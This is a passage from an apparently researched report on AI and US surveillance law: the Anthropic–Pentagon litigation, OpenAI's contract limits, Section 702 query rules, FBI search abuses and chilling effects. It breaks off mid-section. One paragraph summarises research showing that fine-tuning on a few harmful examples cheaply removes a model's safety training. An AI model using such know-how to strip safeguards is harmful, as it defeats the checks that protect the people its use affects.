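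Hegseth used two different laws, so the case went to two courts. The table gives the main rulings.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Three judges refused to suspend the label made under the second law |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
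| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | The judges upheld the label under the second law, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. The law she considered is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage a military system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

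*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington court saw the facts differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas treated the dispute as one over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

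Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now the label stands, so the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in military work. MeriTalk reported after the April ruling that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work and that civilian agencies could keep using it.

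Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse Americans' data, and that question will still be open even if Anthropic wins the rehearing.

### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses but not the whole contract. The original text allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with surveillance law and Pentagon directives. The clause on monitoring did little beyond restating the law. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the phrase "private information" did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers.

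After several days of criticism, OpenAI published two additions on 2 March. One rules out using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the other, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by TechRadar, said the first version had left legitimate questions about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

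Section 702 forbids the government from intentionally targeting anyone known to be in the United States, but the law does not count incidental collection as intentional, even though officials know it will happen. A Pentagon lawyer could read "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause the same way, particularly because the clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and cites FISA. No court has interpreted the clause, so the answers below are only the most natural readings.

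| What someone does with OpenAI's model | Inside the ban? |
|---|---|
| Follows the Ohio woman through phone locations the Pentagon has bought | Yes, this is what the second addition describes |
| Summarises the supplier's intercepted messages, including her emails to him | Probably not, because he is the target |
| Searches intercepted messages for everything she wrote | Arguably yes, since the search is aimed at her, but the government could call it a lawful query |
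| Looks for a foreign spy in a bought file of a million phones, many of them American | Unclear, because nobody chose to track any particular American |
| Asks for a summary, and the model adds her name unprompted | Probably not, because nobody intended it |
| Tracks a foreign student in Ohio who has no green card | No, because the student is not a US person |

The amended clause is much better on purchased records than on incidentally collected messages. It explicitly names purchased records, and the word "use" covers data that another agency bought earlier. It adds little to existing law on incidental collection, which is the most common way for an American's message to enter an intelligence database. A ban on searching for a US person's communications without a court order would have directly addressed the third row of the table.

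Some of the gap matters less because the deal does not cover the NSA. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, which include the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the two additions OpenAI quoted, and a new agreement could have different terms. A Pentagon contract does not bind the FBI, which belongs to the Justice Department.

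OpenAI also argues that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so later changes to those laws could not loosen its limits. The published clauses do not make this clear. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they cite FISA and the other surveillance authorities without specifying a version. The unpublished parts may specify one.

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the Pentagon had not asked for help with bulk data on Americans, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority for such work. Her claim seems inconsistent with the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2021 admission that it bought phone-location data and had searched the American part of it.

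### Who should define acceptable use

The government's case is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that it creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's agenda.

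Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Having to call would be a serious problem during a missile attack, but it is a weak argument against limits on surveillance, because an analyst who wants to search millions of Americans' records can wait for a lawyer's answer.

The government's better argument is that the companies' terms are vague. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, and analysts using Section 702 data handle Americans' messages every day. A company could decide that this work breached its terms, even though Congress had authorised it and a court had approved the rules. Another company might decide otherwise, and the limits on intelligence work would then depend on which company had won the contract.

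Amodei replied that some surveillance is legal only because the law has "not yet caught up" with AI. For example, he said, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a picture of someone's life. He accepted that the military, not companies, should make military decisions, and that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

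The phone-records programme supports his point. For about seven years, government lawyers and the FISC secretly treated the programme as lawful, but an appeals court later ruled that the statute had never authorised it. A company that had agreed to allow "all lawful uses" in 2010 would have had to accept the government's reading of the statute, with no way to check it.

Congress could settle these limits better than a contract could, because a law could bind every agency and supplier at once. Until Congress acts, a company that thinks the law inadequate has a reasonable case for declining the work, but its refusal binds no other supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within days. Anthropic's refusal did draw public attention to the purchased-data gap, which OpenAI then partly closed.

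### What a usage policy can enforce

A usage policy is a set of rules that customers accept when they buy access to a model. Whether a company can enforce it depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | What the company can see | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud, as OpenAI describes its deal | Activity that its classifiers flag or its cleared staff notice | Block requests or end the contract |
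| A copy on the government's systems, such as Claude Gov | Nothing directly | Object, sue or stop supplying new models |
| A model anyone can download | Nothing | Usually nothing, apart from a legal claim against a known user |

Judge Lin called Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov has software that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it. If an official had used Claude to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak or a journalist.

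A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on a classified network. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. But refusals are poorly suited to limiting surveillance, because "Summarise this call and list everyone mentioned" is an ordinary request, and the model usually cannot tell whether the caller is a foreign target or an American whose records the agency using the model should not have.

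The same difficulty limits OpenAI's cloud arrangement. OpenAI runs its own classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. This offers more protection than a contractual rule alone. The classifiers may catch a request for a list of protesters, but they are much less likely to catch a thousand separate summaries that together amount to monitoring. Staff could look for that pattern only if they had access to enough of the records and knew how the agency had obtained them.

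In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to Unit 8200 because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It acted after the newspaper reports, and it said its review had relied on business records, not the customer's content. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud.

Companies cannot cut off access to models that users have already downloaded. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models, whose licence then banned military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to switch the tool off. That month it changed its policy to let US defence agencies use Llama. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help debug a tool for tracking protests in the West through social media, and judged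 that the tool probably ran on a version of Llama.

Users can easily remove refusals from a model whose weights they control. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on as few as ten harmful examples could break the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, and that Llama models were also vulnerable. An agency with its own computers and a capable open model can therefore search its stored records without any company's permission. The remaining restrictions are legal, and the agency's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret them.

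## When a machine's reading counts as a search, and who must approve it

Most legal limits on an agency's archive take effect when somebody runs a query. An AI system can read, label and summarise every message before anyone runs one, so the strength of those limits depends partly on whether that first reading counts as a search.

### Whether software can invade privacy by itself

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *The Washington Post* in December 2005 that a machine's reading of private messages cannot in itself invade privacy. *The New York Times* had just revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Posner wrote that computers first sift the messages for names, phone numbers and other clues, which keeps intelligence officers from reading most of them. A computer, he noted, "is not a sentient being". He thought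 the only good reason to bar officials from reading the messages the computer selected was the fear that they would use them against political enemies.

According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the *Texas Law Review* note, most legal scholarship agrees that a computer alone cannot intrude on anyone's privacy. Schneier disagreed in a 2014 essay for *The Guardian*. People feel comfortable when a dog sees them naked, he wrote, because the dog can't remember the details or tell anyone. A computer can do both, and the person it watches has to trust the operator's word that it doesn't store the information or alert anyone.

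If software read every message that 300 million people send, at 30 messages each a day, and flagged one in a million, it would read 9 billion messages a day and pass 9,000 to analysts. About 20 people could read all the flagged messages, at a minute each.

Those figures support Posner's argument. Officers never see 99.9999% of the messages, and human sifting would expose far more of them. But the flag rate is per message, and each person sends many. Someone who sends 30 a day sends about 11,000 a year. If flags fell at random, that person would have about a 1.1% chance of having a message flagged in a year, and about a 10% chance over ten years.

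An official could also change the rate. Raising it to one in 10,000 would send analysts 900,000 messages a day without collecting anything new, and the people whose messages went unflagged before would have no way to learn of the change. Schneier's objection is strongest here, and language models strengthen it further. The computers Posner described only searched for clues, but a language model could also write a paragraph about each sender, which an official could read in seconds years later.

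Posner is right that a machine's scan of a message does the sender little harm as long as no person reads the message and nothing happens because of the result. Whether those conditions continue to hold depends on the people who control the software and the rules that bind them.

### "Processing" and "query" in the FISC's opinions

In 2023 the FISC accepted a version of Posner's view with an important exception. That year the NSA rewrote its rules for Section 702 data to separate "processing" from a "query". Processing covers any action needed to make the data intelligible, as well as "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". The definition leaves out two kinds of action:

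- one that "presents information for human inspection"
- one that, without human inspection, "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention

A query is "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" messages, or data about them, from what the agency has collected. The NSA's rules exclude processing from this definition, although Section 702 does not.

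The exclusion matters because nearly every query must meet a standard that processing does not. The person running the query must be looking for foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find some, and tailor the search to avoid retrieving other material.

The court approved the change. It reasoned that retrieval is the core of a query, and that everything from the search terms to the retrieved result forms a single action. It thought that converting data into a searchable form barely affects anyone's privacy, because the data stays inert until someone retrieves it. The court also found that processing satisfied the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and thought that processing could even increase people's privacy.

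However, the court recognised that software could seriously disadvantage an American without any person reading a message, for example by adding them to a no-fly list. It therefore treated a machine that retrieves and uses messages much like a person who does so.

The court applied this reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from the larger pool. It held that building them was not a query, because analysts still had to run one to see their contents. The smaller datasets were also less likely to contain Americans' information. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives. Analysts choose whether to use the tool when they run a query, and it returns only results related to their search terms. The CIA's rules have no separate category for processing, but the court found the tool similar enough to what it had approved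 for the NSA.

The table applies the NSA's definitions to things a language model could do with the Istanbul supplier's calls. The court has not ruled on these examples, so the answers are only the most natural readings of the definitions.

| Action | Is it processing? |
|---|---|
| Transcribing and translating every call on arrival | Yes |
| Creating embeddings for semantic search | Yes |
| Tagging a call "possible smuggling", with the tag hidden until somebody searches | Yes |
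| Sending an analyst a daily list of calls with that tag | No, because it presents information to a person |
| Cancelling the supplier's visa because of the tag, with no person involved | No, because it makes use of the information |
| Answering an analyst's question about customs | No, this is a query |

The hidden tag fits the definition, which includes labelling, but it doesn't fit the court's reasoning well. Transcription prepares a call for searching, but a "possible smuggling" tag is a judgment about a person. That judgment may be wrong, and it affects whose calls come up first in every later search.

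### The observability test

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes that automated actions should face closer legal scrutiny only if they make private information "observable", which the note defines broadly as anything people can perceive or interact with.

The idea builds on the work of Orin Kerr, a law professor who argues that a digital search happens when information is exposed to human observation. Kerr left AI out of his analysis because nobody can see how it reaches its results. The note answers that courts can examine the system's inputs and outputs without looking inside it. A person's placement on the no-fly list counts as observable because it has effects in the world, even if no official chose to put them there.

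The note also concludes that AI probably can't run Section 702 queries by itself, so human analysts would remain in charge of every search. Each query needs a factual justification before anyone looks at the data, and a model would probably have to read the data to find one.

The test is simple and addresses automated harm that Posner's argument does not cover. The note concedes that observability determines only when scrutiny begins, not whether an action is lawful. A more serious problem is that some automated actions affect people without becoming visible to anyone, as has already happened at the FBI.

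An FBI system used standing alerts to mark records automatically. One alert marked messages as empty to help staff manage their work. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, the FBI's deletion software could treat any marked record as reviewed by a person and therefore keep it longer. Some of the "empty" records did contain information. The FBI switched off this alert in October 2024 but could not tell which marks had come from alerts and which from people. The court thought the damage was small because the affected records contained so little information.

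A language model that labelled full messages could cause the same fault on a much larger scale, and the FBI would keep the messages for longer even though nobody had observed them.

### Americans whom nobody named

The rules are stricter when an analyst searches with a US-person query term, meaning one reasonably likely to identify a specific US person, such as a name or an email address.

| Agency | What it requires for a search with a US-person term |
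|---|---|
| FBI | A written factual basis, and approval from a lawyer or supervisor unless someone's life or safety is at risk |
| NSA | For searches of content, a statement of facts and advance approval from the agency's lawyers |
| CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | A statement of facts with the search |

All four agencies must record each such term, and the Justice Department reviews every US-person search by the FBI, NSA and CIA afterwards.

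These safeguards depend on what the analyst types. An essay on Just Security argues that a language model can get around them because it matches meaning. An analyst could ask who is organising a protest and receive the name of someone whose messages never use the word "protest", without typing any identifier for that person.

The Ohio woman could come up in the same way. An analyst asks which of the supplier's contacts have discussed getting goods past customs, and the system returns two of her emails. The logged question names no American. The analyst needs a foreign intelligence reason to ask it, but nobody has to approve a search for her, and she is not included in the yearly count of searches for Americans.

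Defenders of the current rules can reply that keyword searches have always done this. Someone who searched the supplier's messages for "tiles" ten years ago could also have found her emails. The general standard also rules out some questions, such as who is organising a protest in Ohio, because the answer would not normally be foreign intelligence.

These replies are sound but incomplete, because AI makes questions about a subject a much better way to find people. A search agent can also find the woman's name in the results and then search for it without the analyst's involvement. Under the FISC's interpretation, that second search is a query with a US-person term if its results go to an analyst, so it should need a factual basis and any required approval before it runs. The agencies have not disclosed whether their systems pause for these checks.

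### Searches that agencies did not treat as searches

The FBI has already run searches for people's communications without treating them as queries. One of its systems had an "advanced filter" for reviewing messages to and from a target. Staff could open a list of everyone who had communicated with the target, sometimes with a count of how often each person appeared, and select a name to see that person's messages.

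After an investigation, the Justice Department told the FISC in February 2025 that each time a user selected a participant, the system ran a new query of the raw data with that participant's account as the search term. To the user, this felt like sorting results already on the screen. If the participant was an American, the FBI should have written down a factual basis for the query and, since 2024, obtained approval.

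The department didn't have the historical data to check whether these searches had followed the rules, and was still working out what records existed. The FBI switched the tool off and promised to notify the court before using it again.

One NSA system could automatically search Section 702 data using the identifiers of people targeted under Executive Order 12333, without anyone confirming that each search met the Section 702 standard. The executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government told the FISA court that suspending the feature "would significantly degrade" the agency's reporting. In December 2024, the government concluded that the searches were lawful because NSA policy narrowed the targets in practice. The court did not think the evidence fully supported this conclusion and ordered the government to provide more information.

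The NSA's feature weakens the claim that human analysts drive every search. A person had chosen each identifier, but for a different programme and under a different definition.

A year later the FISC apparently found a similar fault. On 17 March 2026 it approved the current year of Section 702 collection in an opinion that the government has not published. VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, says the court still objected to filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of the data without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires.

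The reports don't establish whether these filters were in the FBI's old tool, a replacement or another agency's system, but in each case the court's oversight lagged a year behind the software.

The law requires the government to declassify significant FISC opinions, and the government's own documents set a 180-day limit, which expired on 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported the missed deadline later that month. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff then asked the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, to explain the delay by 6 November and name the officials responsible. Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* The opinion was still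 secret when he wrote on 29 October, and no release has come to light since. Congress is therefore debating the search rules without a public account of how agencies most recently broke them.

### What the FBI's search counts omit

The FBI's yearly count of searches for US persons' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 the next year and 5,518 the year after, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall followed new rules. Since 2021 staff have had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, where before it was included by default. In 2024 Congress required a lawyer or supervisor to approve each US-person search, and banned nearly all searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

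Searches also met the standard more often. Justice Department reviews at 17 FBI field divisions, mostly covering late 2023 and 2024, found that 171 of 19,364 searches, or 0.9%, failed it, compared with 4.2% in reviews that the court had summarised in April 2024. One division accounted for 46 of the 171 failures, out of only 396 searches. The department also checked 4,732 searches made with US-person terms after the 2024 law took effect and found that 31 failed.

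The totals have several gaps:

- The count is of searches made with US-person terms, so it leaves out questions about a subject that bring up an American.
- Selections in the participants filter probably went uncounted, because the FBI did not treat them as queries.
- Some staff record their searches wrongly. One quarterly report in late 2024 listed 2,275 US-person searches, 56 that staff had wrongly marked as not involving a US person, and 261 errors in the other direction, of which 113 were deliberate tests.
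- ODNI counts searches by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center separately.
- The figures cover Section 702 data only. When the FBI searches for Americans in data collected under Executive Order 12333, it has no specific query rules and needs only a "valid purpose", according to Just Security.

The filter makes the trend harder to interpret. Agents who could reach an American's messages by clicking on a name had less reason to type it, so part of the fall to 5,518 could reflect a change in method. The 34% rise in 2025, after the FBI switched the filter off, is consistent with that explanation, but also with an ordinary increase in casework. Error rates have the same limit, since auditors can check only recorded searches.

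### Whether each search needs its own justification in court

The Supreme Court has not decided whether searching Section 702 data for information about an American requires a warrant. The leading case against the government's position concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident in Brooklyn whom the FBI arrested in 2011. He pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists and later learned that some of the evidence came from Section 702 surveillance.

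In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, found that the government could lawfully collect a defendant's messages incidentally while targeting foreigners. It held that a later query of the stored messages about a US person is a separate Fourth Amendment event and must itself be reasonable. The court did not decide whether such a query also needs a warrant.

The judges compared the database to a phone seized during an arrest, which police generally need a warrant to search even if they took it lawfully. They also worried about the volume of data. If domestic investigators could search such a store on request, the programme "begins to look more like a dragnet".

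After the case returned to the trial court, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held in a heavily redacted ruling, published in early 2025, that the FBI's searches had violated the Fourth Amendment. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on procedures they believed were lawful. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* calls its analysis probably flawed.

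The FISC, by contrast, judges the Section 702 programme as a whole and doesn't require each search to pass its own constitutional test. Analysts may target only foreigners abroad, agencies must remove or mask irrelevant information about Americans, and each search needs a foreign intelligence purpose. The court holds that these rules together make the searches reasonable, given the government's strong interest in national security.

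The *Texas Law Review* note sides with the FISC because an American's messages to foreign targets cover much less of a person's life than the contents of a phone do. This fairly describes the Ohio woman, who writes to one supplier about tiles. It is less accurate for an immigrant whose relatives, friends and business partners live abroad, if several of them are targets. The messages also reveal more when a model can combine them with other records.

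The FISC's method does limit the government somewhat, because the court has refused to approve search rules that did not suit the data. In February 2025 it rejected part of the government's plan for the certification on drug trafficking, which let the NSA target foreigners with no link to a foreign power, including minor figures in the drug trade. The data would therefore contain many more messages involving Americans that had nothing to do with intelligence. Information about a US person must be *necessary* to protecting the country to qualify as foreign intelligence, while information about a foreigner need only *relate* to it. The court found that the rules did not state this difference clearly enough. A month later it approved similar rules for the other certifications, because their targets were narrower.

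By the same reasoning, the court could require stronger search rules if AI led the NSA to add many more targets or made the stored messages much more revealing, though no published opinion has required them on either ground.

### The arguments over a warrant

In April 2024 an amendment to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

Supporters of a warrant rule argue that the FBI needs a judge's approval to read an American's emails in an ordinary investigation, and should also need it when the other person in the exchange is a foreigner. They also point to the FBI's past misuse of its search powers, including searches for protesters and political donors. Their case is stronger now that the number of searches has fallen to about 20 a day, because a warrant rule would burden the FBI much less than it would have in 2022.

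Opponents of a warrant requirement answer that the government collected the data lawfully, and that investigators don't normally need a new warrant to look again at evidence they hold. Officials also say that many searches concern victims, such as a company under attack by foreign hackers, and that no judge could find probable cause against a victim. The 2024 amendment tried to address this problem with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity searches. Cases outside the exceptions could still move too slowly.

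Workload is a problem, but its size depends on whether agents need a warrant to run a search or only to read what it finds. Requiring a warrant for each of the FBI's 7,413 searches would create about 12 times as many cases as the 606 targets that needed individual FISA orders in 2025. In one quarter of 2024, FBI staff opened the contents after 62 of the 348 searches they ran only for evidence of crime. If that share held for all searches, requiring a warrant only to read the results would bring the court about 1,300 applications a year. That estimate is uncertain because searches only for evidence of crime are an unusual kind.

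AI complicates both designs, because someone has to decide what triggers the warrant.

| Trigger | An analyst types the woman's address | An analyst asks about customs fraud | An agent finds her name and searches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching with a US-person term | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if the system treats the agent's search terms like an analyst's |
| Reading any message to or from an American | Covered | Covered | Covered |

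The broader trigger closes the gap but is too demanding. An analyst reading the supplier's mail would need a warrant each time the woman had written to him, although Section 702 is meant to let analysts read his mail. The NSA also often doesn't know whether an account belongs to an American. A workable rule might let analysts see her emails when a question about the supplier brings them up, but require a warrant before the analyst or the software looks for anything more about her. Agencies would then have to log what the system returned as well as what people typed.

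### Location records and the European test

In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones near the scene. To comply, Google's software had to check the location histories of tens of millions of users.

In Posner's view, only the few users whose details reached the police had grounds to complain. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Louisiana took nearly the opposite view of another such warrant. Although the police learned about only a few people, the court held that making Google search its whole database amounted to a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.

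The Supreme Court's June 2026 reasoning about how much a short location history reveals weakens the "narrow slice" argument for Section 702 searches, because a few records can expose something as private as a whole phone would. But the case concerned records that police demanded from a company, so it doesn't settle whether an agency may search again through messages it already holds.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the British bulk interception rules in force before the Investigatory Powers Act. It divided interception into four stages: collecting and briefly storing the traffic, applying selectors to it, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows as the process goes on. It did not consider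 the intrusion at the first stage particularly serious if the agency discards most of the traffic straight away.

The court then set out eight points on which a country's law must be clear:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for granting authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
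5. the precautions for sharing it
6. the limits on how long interception lasts, how long the agency stores material and when it must erase it
7. supervision by an independent body
8. independent review afterwards

Britain's old system failed because no independent body authorised interception, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to an identifiable person did not need prior internal approval. The 2016 Act added approval by judicial commissioners.

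The European court's approach suits AI better than the FISC's in one respect. The FISC classifies an action as either processing or a query, and the query rules do not apply to processing at all. The European court would treat a model's reading of every message as a small intrusion that still needs safeguards. But its rule on prior approval has the same weakness as the American rules, because it applies only to selectors that identify a person and so would not cover a question about customs fraud, which identifies nobody.

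### Section 702 after the lapse

The rules on queries are part of Section 702, which Congress has let expire. At the end of April 2026, the Senate rejected a three-year renewal, and Congress instead passed a 45-day extension, which ran out on 12 June. Just Security attributes the lapse to disputes over an intelligence nomination and over how much reform the law needed. Lawmakers had long warned that letting it expire would be dangerous, but CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted disagreement over what a lapse would mean in practice.

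The practical effect has been limited so far because collection can continue under the March certification until 17 March 2027. After that, the FISC could not approve another year of collection without a new law, but agencies could still search the messages they had already collected.

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore and extend the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The main reform proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, whose Senate version, S. 4082, would require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications.

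AI has had little part in the debate. Just Security says Congress has not addressed the use of AI in Section 702 surveillance. It reports the Brennan Center's support for the reform act but treats language models as a problem lawmakers have yet to address. It calls for Congress, at a minimum, to require agencies to disclose how their models are trained and how well they work, and to show that the limits on keeping, unmasking and searching data still work when a model is used. The warrant proposal in S. 4082 would therefore leave open what happens when a model identifies an American it was not asked to find.

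The immediate fight is over whether to renew Section 702 quickly. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) described a plan to attach an extension to the must-pass yearly defence bill before a Democratic majority that is more likely to demand reform takes over. Sledge reported that privacy advocates accuse the Democrats behind the push, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, of ignoring the voters who had just elected that majority. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) covered a coalition's appeal to keep Section 702 out of any must-pass bill. Supporters of a quick renewal can point to the March deadline, which would leave the new Congress about ten weeks to agree on reforms that have divided lawmakers for years.

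By 18 November, congressional leaders had not settled whether the defence bill would include the extension. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026) has nine divisions. The extension would most likely be in the intelligence authorisation act or the final division, "Other Matters". If Congress does not renew Section 702 through this bill or another, the last certification expires on 17 March.

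## Harms and benefits on record

In the debate over renewing Section 702, reformers cite searches that broke the rules, and officials cite attacks they prevented. Outsiders can check the violations more easily than the successes, because courts and inspectors general publish many of the violations, while the agencies choose which successes to release. Nearly all of these cases predate agencies' use of language models, so most claims about what AI adds are inferences.

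### Improper searches

The FBI's misuse of Section 702 data is the best-documented harm. *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023) describes a FISC opinion from April 2022 that the government released a year later. FBI staff had run more than 278,000 searches of raw surveillance data without meeting the legal standard. They searched for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign ties to justify a search.

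A Brennan Center summary also lists members of Congress, a congressional chief of staff, journalists and political commentators. FBI searches used to include Section 702 data by default, which probably explains much of the total. It doesn't explain the searches for protesters and donors, because somebody had to decide to search for them as a group.

From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to get a warrant before opening Americans' Section 702 messages in a narrow class of criminal investigations. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer who testified to the Senate in January, says the FBI never complied.

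Compliance has improved since Congress tightened the search rules in 2024, as far as auditors can tell. But the FBI has run more sensitive searches, which use terms connected with political, media or religious organisations, or with prominent people in them. The number rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the PCLOB staff report, while the FBI's searches for US persons as a whole rose by only a third. An FBI lawyer must approve a search about a religious figure, and the deputy director must approve one about a politician or journalist.

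The FBI told the PCLOB staff that it had not formally studied the increase, but thought the likely causes were "significant operational need" and staff becoming more familiar with the rules. Both are possible. A search for a senator's email address may be meant to check whether foreign hackers have broken into it, and the staff found few violations. But the increase would also fit growing political interest in the FBI's critics, and the published figures do not separate searches for victims from searches for suspects.

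Individual analysts have also misused the NSA's tools for private reasons. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 proven cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. At least eight involved a current or former partner. One woman suspected her husband of an affair and had the agency collect calls on a number she had found in his phone. The system recorded her husband's voice. Another employee listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years. A soldier searched for six email addresses belonging to his ex-girlfriend on his first day with access.

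| How the misuse came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The employee admitted it, often because of a lie-detector test | 5 |
| Staff reviewed the search logs | 4 |
| The employee's agency or a compliance office found it | 2 |
| A woman suspected that her partner was listening to her calls | 1 |

Twelve cases in ten years is a small number for an agency of that size, but five came to light because the employee admitted the misuse, which suggests that others went undetected. When log reviews caught misuse, they did so much faster. They exposed the soldier within four days, while another man's search for his girlfriend's number stayed hidden for seven years. Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them, and the letter records no prosecutions.

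AI mostly increases the scale of this kind of misuse. An analyst who once got a list of a partner's calls could now ask for a written account of the partner's month. Software can also help catch offenders, for example by comparing each employee's searches with the names of their family and contacts. This works less well when senior officials approve the misuse. Between 1967 and 1973 the NSA searched international communications for about 1,650 Americans on watch lists, including Martin Luther King. Most of the names came from other agencies. A check of the logs would not have flagged these searches, because they were official policy. Congress passed FISA in 1978 partly in response to such abuses.

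### Self-censorship

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or reading because they think they are being watched. It is hard to measure, since researchers have to detect what people did not do. The Snowden disclosures gave researchers a natural experiment, because millions of people learned about the surveillance in the same month.

The legal scholar Jon Penney counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. He chose subjects from a Homeland Security list of terms related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell about 19%, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

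A simple average can mislead if readership was already falling, so Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the two periods:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × (after June 2013) + β₃ × (months since June 2013)

β₂ measures a sudden drop, and β₃ measures any change in the longer trend. The model showed an immediate loss of 995,085 views a month, about a third of the level in May 2013, and no significant change in the trend. Two months had extreme values because fighting in Gaza sent readers to the article on Hamas. When Penney dealt with this problem, he also found a change in the long-term trend, which he took as a sign of a lasting effect.

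Critics and reviewers have raised several problems:

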